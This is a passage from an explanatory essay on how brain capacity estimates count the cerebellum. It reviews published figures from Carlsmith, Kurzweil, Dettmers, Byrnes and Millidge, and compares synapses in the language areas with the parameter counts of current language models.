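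| All synapses, newer Purkinje figures | 7.8–22.8 trillion | 140–150 trillion | 5–16% |
| The same, with only 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron | 7.8–22.8 trillion | 16 trillion | 48–140% |
| Purkinje inputs that are not silent | 1.5–4.5 trillion | no matching count | unknown |
| Purkinje inputs as artificial weights of two bits each | 0.9–2.8 trillion | no matching count | unknown |

The discounts in the last two rows should not be multiplied together, because both account for silent synapses. The quarter of a bit is an average over all the synapses on a Purkinje cell, including the silent ones.

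Published brain estimates nearly always count one parameter per synapse, so the row with the newer Purkinje figures is the right one to compare with them. The total in that row adds 5 to 16 per cent to a count of the neocortex alone. Textbook figures for synapses in the neocortex differ by a factor of four, which is a much larger uncertainty.

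## How have estimates of the brain's computing capacity counted the cerebellum?

Most published estimates of the brain's capacity give operations per second rather than parameters. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and engineers write the rate as FLOP/s, for floating-point operations per second. Nobody can measure this rate in a brain, so estimators work out a figure for one small part and multiply:

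capacity = number of units × operations per unit per second

The cerebellum's share of an estimate of the brain's computing capacity depends largely on the unit used. The cerebellum has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, 10 per cent of its mass, and 2 to 14 per cent of its synapses.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collected more than twenty estimates of the brain's computing capacity for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation interested in when AI might match people. The table compares Carlsmith's own estimate and a later one by Steven Byrnes with some of those collected, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers. The last column subtracts the cerebellum's share of whatever each estimate counts.

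| Estimate | Unit | Whole brain (operations per second) | Without the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | mass or volume | 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (2005), from a simulated cerebellum | neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (2012) | circuits in the neocortex | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Dettmers (2015) | neurons | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith, signals at synapses | synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2–14% lower |
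| Carlsmith, firing of neurons | neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 80% lower |
| Byrnes (2023) | synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴, after rounding |

### Kurzweil's simulated cerebellum

One of Kurzweil's 2005 estimates started from a simulation at the University of Texas. It reproduced the function of a piece of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons and needed about 100 million calculations per second:

10⁸ calculations ÷ 10⁴ neurons = 10⁴ calculations per neuron

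10⁴ calculations × 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁵ calculations per second

The estimated number of neurons in the brain has since fallen from 100 billion to about 86 billion, which barely changes Kurzweil's estimate. The bigger problem is that he applied the computation needed to simulate a cerebellar neuron to every neuron in the brain, although nearly all cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells.

The estimate could instead assume that the computation needed depends on the number of synapses. The cerebellum averages roughly 50 to 330 synapses per neuron, so 10,000 calculations per second per neuron is equivalent to 30 to 200 per synapse. At that rate, the neocortex alone, with 140 to 150 trillion synapses, would need between 4 × 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The estimate for the whole brain would rise by a factor of 5 to 30, and the cerebellum's share would fall from four fifths to between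 2 and 14 per cent. This assumes that the simulated piece of cerebellum had as many synapses per neuron as a real human cerebellum, and it may well have had fewer.

Kurzweil treated the cerebellum differently in his other estimates. In 1999 he assumed that the brain had 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performed 200 calculations per second. This gave a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A thousand connections is far too many for a cerebellar granule cell and too few for a neocortical neuron, but the errors partly cancel, and his total of 100 trillion connections is not far below the neocortex's real count. In 2012 he left out the cerebellum completely and counted only "pattern recognisers", his name for a repeating circuit in the neocortex. He assumed each needed 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles per second, for a total of 10¹⁴ calculations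 per second.

### What drives Dettmers's figure?

Dettmers's estimate is about a million times higher than Kurzweil's from 2005. He called the cerebellum the brain's supercomputer and thought it did almost all of the brain's computation, although he gave the cerebrum almost all of the important functions. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used on images, and described granule and Purkinje cells in detail. His final multiplication, however, used one typical neuron for the whole brain:

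86 billion neurons × 200 steps per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 × (50 × 5) × 5 ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

The part in brackets represents 50 dendrites with five branches each. The other two fives are the number of recent time steps that affect the present one, the first for the synapses and the second for the branches.

In Dettmers's estimate, the factors after the synapse count multiply the result by 6,250, which amounts to a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, at every combination of recent moments. Byrnes objected in 2021 that each synapse sits on only one branch, so the computations for synapses and branches should be added rather than multiplied. He also pointed out that a simulation can carry forward a summary of the recent past, and that most synapses are inactive at any given moment. His rough recalculation was 50,000 times lower, though he meant it as a criticism,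 not as his own estimate. Before Byrnes wrote this, Dettmers had said in an online comment that he still stood by his article.

The 10,000 synapses per neuron are also a problem. They imply 860 trillion synapses in the brain, although Dettmers himself put the total at about 10 trillion. The cerebellum supplies 80 per cent of his result only because the formula gives every granule cell 10,000 synapses and 250 branches. In his own description, a granule cell has about 15 synapses and 12 branches. Putting those numbers into the same formula gives:

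200 × 15 × 5 × 12 × 5 = 900,000 operations per second

The typical neuron in his calculation needs 12.5 billion. At 900,000 each, all the granule cells together need about 6 × 10¹⁶, less than a ten-thousandth of his total.

The cerebellum would still dominate the estimate because of its Purkinje cells. Dettmers assumed there were 100 million of them, each with 100,000 synapses and about 10,000 branches. By his formula they would need 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than twice as many as the neocortex. With the 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells that anatomists have counted, the figure falls to between 0.75 and 1.5 × 10²⁰. If we also stop pairing synapses with branches and moments, it falls to between 3 and 6 × 10¹⁴, or 1 to 2 per cent of what the neocortex would need on the same basis. The estimate for the cerebellum is therefore so high mainly because of this pairing, which is probably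 wrong.

### Two cerebellums in one estimate

Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough to do everything a human brain can do. His main calculation was:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

He allowed between one and 100 operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

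The upper synapse count, 10¹⁵, equals 100 billion neurons multiplied by 10,000 synapses each, so it includes hundreds of trillions of cerebellar synapses that don't exist. The lower count, 10¹⁴, is smaller than the usual figure for the neocortex alone. With realistic numbers for the neocortex and cerebellum, leaving out the cerebellum lowers the total by 2 to 14 per cent.

That share could be larger if cerebellar synapses carry signals more often than neocortical ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate, based on energy use, that neocortical neurons fire 0.16 times per second on average. If granule cells fired once per second, a cerebellum with 10 trillion synapses would handle about 30 per cent of the signals in the neocortex and cerebellum combined. But he estimates that the cerebellum uses less than 10 per cent of the brain's energy. Signals use energy, so this is some reason to doubt that the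 share is so high, although a signal may not use the same amount of energy in both structures.

Carlsmith separately estimated the computation involved in determining whether a neuron fires. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 100 to a million operations per second each, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The cerebellum accounts for four fifths of this total because a granule cell is assigned as many operations as the largest neuron in the neocortex. The upper figure allows for a detailed electrical simulation of each cell, which seems excessive for a granule cell that combines four inputs. Carlsmith rounded everything to powers of ten, so none of this changes his final range, but it would matter to anyone who took a single number from this part of the calculation.

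### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith also tried a different method, which starts with an artificial system that can do part of the brain's work. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about a billion operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ per second at ten pictures per second. In the middle version of his estimate, he assumed that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as many, and that it occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex. Then:

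whole brain = 10¹² ÷ (1% × visual cortex's share of the brain)

Carlsmith measured that share in neurons and put it at 1 to 10 per cent. He noted that it would probably be larger if measured by volume, energy use or synapses, because the neocortex accounts for more of the brain's total in each of these than it does in neurons. We can estimate the difference by taking the figure in Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which puts the visual cortex at 18 per cent of the neocortex, and assuming that mass and synapses are evenly distributed across the neocortex.

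| Share measured by | Visual cortex's share of the brain | Estimate (operations per second) | Share without the cerebellum | Estimate without the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1–10% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 6–59% | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mass or volume | 15% | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ | 16% | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 15–18% | 5.7 to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 18% | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Leaving out the cerebellum lowers the neuron-based estimate about sixfold and the others by less than 15 per cent. It also removes most of the disagreement between the methods, since the neuron-based range then includes the other two results. Much of the apparent uncertainty about how to scale up from the visual cortex therefore comes from counting granule cells. The assumptions about image recognition are far less certain, and Carlsmith gave this method little weight.

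### From operations to parameters

Carlsmith's figures were meant partly for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used them in 2020 to forecast when it would become feasible to train very capable AI systems. The computing rate she took from him was for the whole brain, including the cerebellum. She also needed a parameter count, because a network with more parameters generally needs more training data.

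In an ordinary artificial network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs. So:

parameters = operations per second ÷ (2 × runs per second)

A rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second corresponds to 50 trillion parameters if the network runs ten times per second, and to 500 trillion if it runs once per second. A brain has no fixed number of runs per second, so the conversion requires assuming one, and that assumption can affect the result far more than whether the cerebellum's synapses are included. The conversion also carries over any error in the rate. If the rate came from counting neurons, four fifths of the resulting parameters belong to the cerebellum. Going back to the synapse count that Carlsmith started from is simpler.

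### What Byrnes revised

Byrnes started from Carlsmith's calculation and lowered it. He argued that 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher number comes from counting every neuron as a neocortical pyramidal cell, which has thousands of synapses. Assuming one operation per signal, he set a very conservative upper limit of 10¹⁴ operations per second for human-level AI. In 2023, a single high-end gaming graphics card could do about that many, and he thought it 75 per cent likely that one gaming PC would be enough.

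Byrnes says the cerebellum has half of the brain's neurons, but it has about four fifths. The error doesn't affect his estimate, because he counts synapses rather than neurons.

He also expects a machine to need far fewer operations than a simulation of neurons would, perhaps 100 times fewer, though he doesn't justify that number. In December 2025 he illustrated the point with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. A programmer who wanted to imitate it in every detail needed a processor about 1,000 times as fast as the console's, but ordinary PCs in the 1990s could run the same games with a rougher imitation.

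His corrections of June 2024 concern memory. He had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, based on the size of language models and the part of the cortex that holds similar knowledge. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also admitted that he had blurred the difference between how much a memory holds and how much it could hold, which matters because a system that is still learning needs a lot of spare capacity. Neither correction changed his view about the gaming PC.

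Byrnes left the cerebellum out of his memory estimate. The omission may not be serious, because the neocortex could hold much more. The perceptron model of the Purkinje cell, at a quarter of a bit per synapse, gives the cerebellum a capacity of 75 to 700 gigabytes. The same storage per synapse would give the neocortex about 4,500 gigabytes. These capacities can't be compared directly with Byrnes's estimate of what people have actually stored.

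One commenter on Byrnes's article argued that the cerebellum would be especially inefficient to simulate on a graphics card. Such cards are fastest when they multiply full tables of numbers, but the table of connections between mossy fibres and granule cells is nearly all zeros. If a granule cell could connect to any of 100 nearby fibres but uses only four, 96 per cent of the multiplications involve zeros when the card works through the whole table. The cerebellum's share of the computation needed to simulate a brain could therefore be larger than its share of the brain's synapses. A different chip or program could avoid this extra computation.

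### Is the neuron count a red herring?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, has called the cerebellum's huge number of neurons a red herring. In his view, the unit of computation is the synapse, and granule cells have only three or four synapses each. He wrote that their contribution was "not even in the trillions of synapses".

Cannell's figure of "under a trillion" synapses is right for the inputs to granule cells but too low for the whole cerebellum. The synapses that granule cells form on Purkinje cells bring the total to between 3 and 23 trillion. His broader point still holds, because even 23 trillion is small compared with the neocortex's total. He also believes the cerebellum takes part in nearly everything the cortex does and may help to train it.

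Elephants are a good test of whether total neuron count measures ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, measured with the isotropic fractionator. That is three times the human number, and 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had more than twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many as the human cortex.

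At Kurzweil's 10,000 calculations per second per neuron, an elephant's brain would have a capacity of 2.6 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second and a person's 8.6 × 10¹⁴. Without the cerebellum, the figures fall to about 6 × 10¹³ for the elephant and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for the person. Counting the cerebellum therefore gives the elephant three times a person's capacity, which does not match how well the two species reason. Leaving it out gives the elephant about a third of a person's capacity.

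Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. The elephant result is evidence against that idea, and she and her colleagues took it as support for the view that ability follows the number in the cortex alone.

For most mammals, the choice between these two measures would make little difference. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that in five species of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes pigs and antelopes, the cerebellum holds 82 per cent of the brain's neurons in 11 per cent of its mass, which is close to the human figures. When every species has roughly the same ratio, including the cerebellum multiplies each count by about the same amount and hardly changes their order. The elephant is useful for comparing the two measures because its ratio is ten times the usual one.

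Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons handle signals from the trunk and from very low-pitched calls, and have little to do with the cortex. If so, a brain can have more cerebellar neurons without being better at reasoning, but the human cerebellum may still contribute to reasoning.

The elephant comparison also doesn't prove that cortical neurons are the right thing to count. An elephant's cortical grey matter, the part that contains the cell bodies, has about a sixth as many neurons per milligram as a human's, which suggests that the neurons are larger. Larger neurons may each have more synapses, so counting synapses could put elephants closer to humans.

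### Equivalent in what sense?

Carlsmith says that asking how many operations are "equivalent" to the brain is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The question has no answer until we know what the bricks are for. He distinguishes four meanings of "equivalent", and whether to include the cerebellum depends on which one we mean.

If we only want a machine that performs the same tasks, by whatever method, then whether to count the cerebellum depends on the tasks. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested considering whether some tasks could do without the cerebellum. Carlsmith agreed that many tasks, perhaps including language and scientific reasoning, probably don't need the whole brain. But he wanted his estimate to cover everything people can do, including neurosurgery and calligraphy, so he counted the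 cerebellum. He also doubted that leaving it out would justify reducing the estimate by 80 per cent, given its small share of the brain's mass, energy use and probably synapses.

If a machine has to work in the same way as a brain, an estimate of the computing capacity it needs should include the cerebellum. A faithful copy needs all of the cerebellum's roughly 69 billion granule cells, even for tasks that a person without a cerebellum could learn.

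A third meaning concerns what engineers could find through training. The cerebellum might matter more during training than in the finished system. If it mainly helps the neocortex learn, as Ohmae and Ohmae suspect it does for language in childhood, a network might need extra capacity during training that it could later do without.

People sometimes compare the brain's parts with those of a computer. Carlsmith uses the V100, a graphics processor, to show that this can be very misleading. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴, because each arithmetic operation takes many transistors. Each granule cell may likewise do only a small part of a larger calculation.

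An estimate meant to ensure enough computing power for every human ability should therefore include the cerebellum, which adds little to the total if the estimate counts synapses. But if the question is how large a network has to be to handle language, the estimate should include only the part of the cerebellum that language uses, if any.

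## How large a model would match the brain's language capacity, with and without the cerebellum?

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge published one of the few estimates that treat language separately from the rest of the brain. He assumed that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter and that each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses, which gives 16 trillion parameters for the whole cortex.

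Next, Millidge estimated the share of the cortex that handles language, counting Broca's area and Wernicke's area. Anatomists divide the cortex into about 50 numbered areas, and these two regions take up three of them, so he put their share at 6 per cent. That gave him 400 to 700 million neurons, and therefore 400 to 700 billion parameters. PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, had 540 billion. He concluded that the language models of 2022 were already about as good at language as people, to within a factor of ten.

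His arithmetic doesn't quite work:

16 billion neurons × 6% × 1,000 synapses = 960 billion parameters

A range of 400 to 700 billion corresponds to 2.5 to 4.4 per cent of the cortex. Millidge remarked that 6 per cent seemed a little high, so he may have lowered the figure without saying so.

None of those language parameters are in the cerebellum, which he estimated separately. He assumed about five synapses per granule cell, and 15 million Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, and estimated that the cerebellum has 0.5 to 1 trillion parameters. He estimated 10 to 30 trillion for the whole brain. By these figures, the cerebellum has between 2 and 10 per cent of the brain's parameters, close to its share of the brain's synapses. However, he assumed far fewer synapses in both the cerebellum and the whole brain than the anatomical estimates do.

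### How much of the brain is selective for language?

Wolna and colleagues' scans provide a better figure than three areas out of 50. They counted the voxels in each person that responded clearly more strongly to sentences than to nonwords, within the 20 regions they found to be language-selective. These voxels totalled 22.1 cubic centimetres on average, about the size of a large strawberry, which Wolna and colleagues give as roughly 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter.

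The figure of 3.5 per cent is less certain than the volume of 22.1 cubic centimetres. The published paper also reports an average grey matter volume of 942 cubic centimetres, measured after the researchers had stretched each brain to fit a standard template, and 22.1 is 2.3 per cent of that. In a preprint from December 2025, Wolna and colleagues gave the same 3.5 per cent alongside a total of 1,539 cubic centimetres, which would make the share 1.4 per cent. A news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences puts the language regions at about 5 per cent of the whole brain, which would be around three large strawberries. The published abstract says only that they fill less than 5 per cent of the grey matter.

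Even the volume depends partly on how it is defined. Longer scans average out more noise, so more voxels pass a statistical threshold. The volume also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 12.8 cubic centimetres.

Wolna and colleagues don't report separate totals for the cortex and the cerebellum, but they list the size of each area they searched. The areas that contained a language-selective region add up to 235 cubic centimetres in the cortex and 15.8 in the cerebellum. Taking the most responsive 10 per cent of each, as they did when they measured responses, gives:

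cortex: 235 × 10% ≈ 23.5 cubic centimetres

cerebellum: 15.8 × 10% ≈ 1.6 cubic centimetres

Adding the two cerebellar regions that also responded to the spatial memory task would raise the second figure to 2.3.

This split depends heavily on the 10 per cent rule, but it can be checked roughly against the voxels that passed the statistical threshold. The main language areas in the left half of the cortex took up 15.2 of the 22.1 cubic centimetres, and the matching areas on the right took up 3.6, leaving 3.3 for the other ten regions, only three of which are in the cerebellum. So 1.6 looks about right, or slightly high.

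To turn these volumes into shares, we need the size of each structure. *Cerebellar Volumes and Sensorimotor Behavior in Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives lobule volumes that add up to 129 cubic centimetres in the comparison group, excluding the strip along the midline. Stretching the cerebellum as much as Wolna and colleagues stretched the average brain would make that about 160 cubic centimetres, so the 1.6 cubic centimetres in the cerebellum are 1 per cent of it. The other 780 cubic centimetres of grey matter are nearly all cortex, so the 23.5 cubic centimetres there are 3 per cent.

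Language-selective tissue therefore seems to fill about 3 per cent of the cortex and 1 per cent of the cerebellum. The cerebellum's signal is weaker, so scans may miss some of its language voxels. A cautious estimate can use 3.5 per cent for both.

### The answer in parameters

The number of synapses per neuron matters more than these small differences in volume. Stereology gives an average of about 7,000 for the neocortex, so:

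16.3 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses × 3.5% ≈ 4.0 trillion parameters

The estimates for the whole cerebellum run from 3.3 to 22.8 trillion synapses, depending mostly on how many inputs a Purkinje cell has:

3.3 to 22.8 trillion synapses × 3.5% ≈ 0.1 to 0.8 trillion parameters

The table compares several ways of counting, including two common mistakes.

| Way of counting | Cortex | Cerebellum | Total |
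|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex alone | 4.0 trillion | none | 4.0 trillion |
| 3.5% of both structures | 4.0 trillion | 0.1–0.8 trillion | 4.1–4.8 trillion |
| 3% of the cortex, 1% of the cerebellum | 3.4 trillion | 0.03–0.2 trillion | 3.5–3.7 trillion |
| 3.5% of both, 7,000 synapses for every neuron (a mistake) | 4.0 trillion | 17 trillion | 21 trillion |
| 3.5% of both, one parameter per neuron (a mistake) | 0.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |

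Including the cerebellum raises the estimate by 3 to 20 per cent if language takes up the same share of both structures, and by 1 to 7 per cent if the shares are worked out from the scans. Textbook synapse counts for the cortex range from 60 to 240 trillion, and that range alone would put the cortical part of the estimate between 2 and 8 trillion.

With either mistake, including the cerebellum makes the estimate about five times larger, so an estimate that changes that much probably relies on a neuron count at some step.

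Using 3.5 per cent of the cortex hardly changes Millidge's result. With his 1,000 synapses per neuron, it gives 570 billion, in the middle of his range. The sevenfold increase to 4 trillion comes entirely from using 7,000 synapses per neuron instead. Millidge chose 1,000 partly because it was easy to work with, and partly because many cortical neurons are not the large pyramidal cells that have the most synapses. But the 7,000 figure is an average over all neocortical neurons, so it already allows for the smaller ones.

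### What if language uses much more of the cerebellum?

LeBel and colleagues could predict activity across most of the posterior cerebellum from the meaning of a story, so 1 per cent may be far too low. Researchers also disagree about how much of the cortex is involved in language. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a core network of frontal and temporal areas that is specific to language and causally important for it. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (Drijvers, Small and Skipper, 2025) replies that confining language to a small, fixed set of regions does not fit the imaging evidence.

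Wolna and colleagues accept that language can engage much of the brain. A story about a misunderstanding activates areas that people use to think about other minds, and a horror story can activate the amygdala. But they don't count these as language areas, because the same areas also respond when no words are involved. An estimate of model size could reasonably include or exclude these areas, depending on what the model has to do. A network that only has to parse sentences needs less capacity than one that also has to understand why the characters quarrelled.

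If language uses all of Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb on both sides, it uses about half of the cerebellum. These regions make up 47 per cent of the cerebellum in the autism study's comparison group, and about half of the grey matter in the single cerebellum that *Three-Dimensional Digital Reconstruction of the Cerebellar Cortex* describes. *Asymmetric scaling of cerebellar cortex and deep nuclei reshapes input-output architecture*, a comparison of marmosets, macaques and humans, gives 40 per cent for Crus I and Crus II alone. Half of the cerebellum's synapses would be 1.7 to 11.4 trillion, which would raise the total from 4 trillion to between 5.7 and 15.4 trillion. At the upper end, the cerebellum would contribute nearly three times as much as the cortex.

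That case uses a broad definition of language for the cerebellum and a narrow one for the cortex. A story that engages half of the cerebellum also engages a large part of the cortex. If it engaged half of the cortex too, that half would have 57 trillion synapses, and the cerebellum would again add only 3 to 20 per cent. The cerebellum can make up most of the estimate only if language uses a much larger share of it than of the cortex. The scans suggest that language-selective tissue takes up a smaller share of the cerebellum than of the cortex. An adult can also lose most of the cerebellum and still follow a conversation, which would be odd if it held most of the brain's language parameters.

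### Next to today's models

The companies that make the most capable language models mostly keep the models' sizes secret. Outsiders often put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not confirmed this figure. The numbers are firmer for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion.

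Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both mixtures of experts, networks that divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-V3 about 37 billion. The total number of parameters is the better number to compare with a synapse count, since brain estimates include every synapse whether or not it is carrying a signal. The number of active parameters is more comparable to Carlsmith's estimate of the computation a brain performs each second.

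By either number, these models are smaller than the 4 trillion that the synapse count suggests, and they write fluent prose in dozens of languages. *10T vs 100T parameter sparse MoE's* (2025), a short essay, notes that current models speak more languages fluently than any one person. It still ranks the brain as larger, comparing models of at most about 10 trillion parameters with a brain of 100 trillion. That comparison includes the synapses people use to see, walk and remember, as well as those they use for language. Leaving out the cerebellum would not change the ranking, because the cortex alone has more than 100 trillion synapses.

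Much smaller models also do well. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models of any size, according to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI bases this on several measures, including a science exam and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, which at four bits per parameter can hold at most 64 billion parameters, less than a sixtieth of 4 trillion.

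For the secret models, the computing power used in training offers a clue. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. A standard rule of thumb is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of computation, a model does best when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the rule gives 120 × parameters² = 10²⁶, or about 0.9 trillion parameters. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than this because it is cheaper to run, so the actual parameter count is probably lower.

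However, the rule gives only the active parameters of a mixture of experts, and the total could be many times larger. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the 10²⁶ limit includes the later stages of training, but a reply points out that it applies only to "most" models, so the largest may have used more. A few closed models may therefore have as many parameters as the language areas have synapses. These models also prove theorems and write software, so their size is a poor guide to what language alone requires.

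### A moving target

The size a network needs for a given ability keeps falling. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms rather than more computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which puts models and tests on a common scale, estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

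We can convert this into parameters. If parameters and training text shrink by the same factor, a sixfold yearly fall in computation means about 2.4 (the square root of six) times fewer parameters each year, or 36 times fewer over four years. A model as good as PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters in 2022, would then need only about 15 billion in 2026. The conversion is crude, but it is consistent with small models now outperforming much larger ones from a few years ago.

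Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has dropped by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. In a summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) note that a model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, between fivefold and tenfold a year.

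Price is only loosely related to size. A model can become cheaper without having fewer parameters if chips improve, companies compete harder, or it reaches the answer in fewer steps. These figures therefore don't show that the necessary number of parameters falls thirteenfold a year.

Still, if the number falls at all, no fixed model size can be equivalent to the brain's language areas. Those areas have about 4 trillion synapses from one year to the next, while the artificial network that can do the same work gets smaller. A brain-equivalent model size therefore depends both on the brain and on how well engineers can train networks at the time, so an exact figure would need a date.

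The fall must stop somewhere, because a network needs room to store its knowledge. In 2019 Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that a person learning English stores about 12.5 million bits of linguistic knowledge, or 1.5 megabytes, most of it about what words mean. At the limit of two bits per parameter, this would fit in about 6 million parameters. If cortical synapses store a quarter of a bit each, like those in the Purkinje cell model, 4 trillion of them could hold a trillion bits, 80,000 times that estimate.

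A network of 6 million parameters would not talk like an adult, because using a language quickly in new situations takes more than storage. But the gap makes it unlikely that the brain needs trillions of language synapses to store vocabulary and grammar. Those synapses may make learning fast and reliable despite noise, or do things that language tests don't measure.

The model size needed depends just as much on which ability is being matched. Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text, and even a small version of GPT-3 did better than they did. Matching people at predicting text takes perhaps a billion parameters or fewer, but following the plot of a long novel or noticing that a friend's "fine" means the opposite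 takes more.

Better training methods reduce the model size needed to match the brain's language capacity, but they affect the cerebellum's relative contribution much less. They change how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, and the cerebellum still adds the same percentage unless that number changes differently for cerebellar and cortical synapses.

### Is an order of magnitude good enough?

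Millidge could defend his estimate by pointing out that he called himself "pretty uncertain" and said he would be surprised if he was wrong by more than a factor of 10 to 100. The corrected figure of 4 trillion is six to ten times his, which is within that margin. His estimate was also more useful in 2022 than the common comparison of language models with a whole brain of 100 trillion synapses. That comparison implied that PaLM was nearly 200 times too small, while Millidge thought it was about the right size, and the next few years of progress suggest he was closer.

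An estimate with a margin that wide is hard to test, though, because a factor of 100 either side of 550 billion parameters runs from 5.5 billion, small enough for a phone, to 55 trillion, larger than any model a company has announced. Millidge applied the same method to hearing and vision, where it did worse.

| Ability | Share of the cortex | Millidge's estimate | Model of the time | Estimate divided by model size |
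|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 0.4–0.7 trillion | PaLM, 540 billion | about 1 |
| Hearing | 7% | 0.7–1 trillion | Whisper, over 1 billion | several hundred |
| Vision | 30% | 3–5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, 0.9 billion | several thousand |

OpenAI's Whisper network transcribes speech nearly as well as people do. If one synapse were equivalent to one parameter, it should have needed hundreds of times as many parameters as it has. Millidge suggested that artificial networks may use their parameters far more efficiently than the brain uses its synapses, or that the brain may do far more than the models do. For example, the auditory cortex also picks out one voice at a party and recognises tunes. Similarly, people can follow a moving scene, while the image generator Stable Diffusion makes only still pictures.

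Both explanations are plausible, but either could apply to language too. The method's apparent success with language may therefore be partly luck, since the largest language models in 2022 happened to be about as large as the estimate. If the largest had been ten times larger or smaller, the comparison would have been different.

The order-of-magnitude defence works better for the cerebellum. Including cerebellar tissue would have added only 3 to 20 per cent to Millidge's language figure, which is too small to matter in such a rough estimate. Treating granule cells like cortical neurons would have mattered, because a factor of five is most of an order of magnitude.

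### Data, reused weights and knowledge

People learn language from far less text than models do. Millidge calculated that someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. Recent models train on more than 10 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as much. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 4 trillion parameters should be trained on 80 trillion tokens, or roughly 8,000 such lifetimes of reading.

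More training text can make up for a smaller model. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed its earlier 280-billion-parameter model Gopher after training on more than four times as much text. The brain may do the reverse, using many synapses to make up for having little data. Millidge considered this but thought it more likely that the brain learns better from each example. People can choose what to look at and whom to ask, and evolution has had a long time to improve how they learn. He also argued that small and large mammals take in similar amounts of visual data, so if data were the main limit, evolution would have had little reason to keep enlarging the visual cortex.

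If either account is right, 4 trillion is a poor estimate of the size needed for a network that can be trained on the whole internet. It might be a better estimate for a network that had to learn language from what one child hears, but nobody knows how to train a network of that size on so little data.

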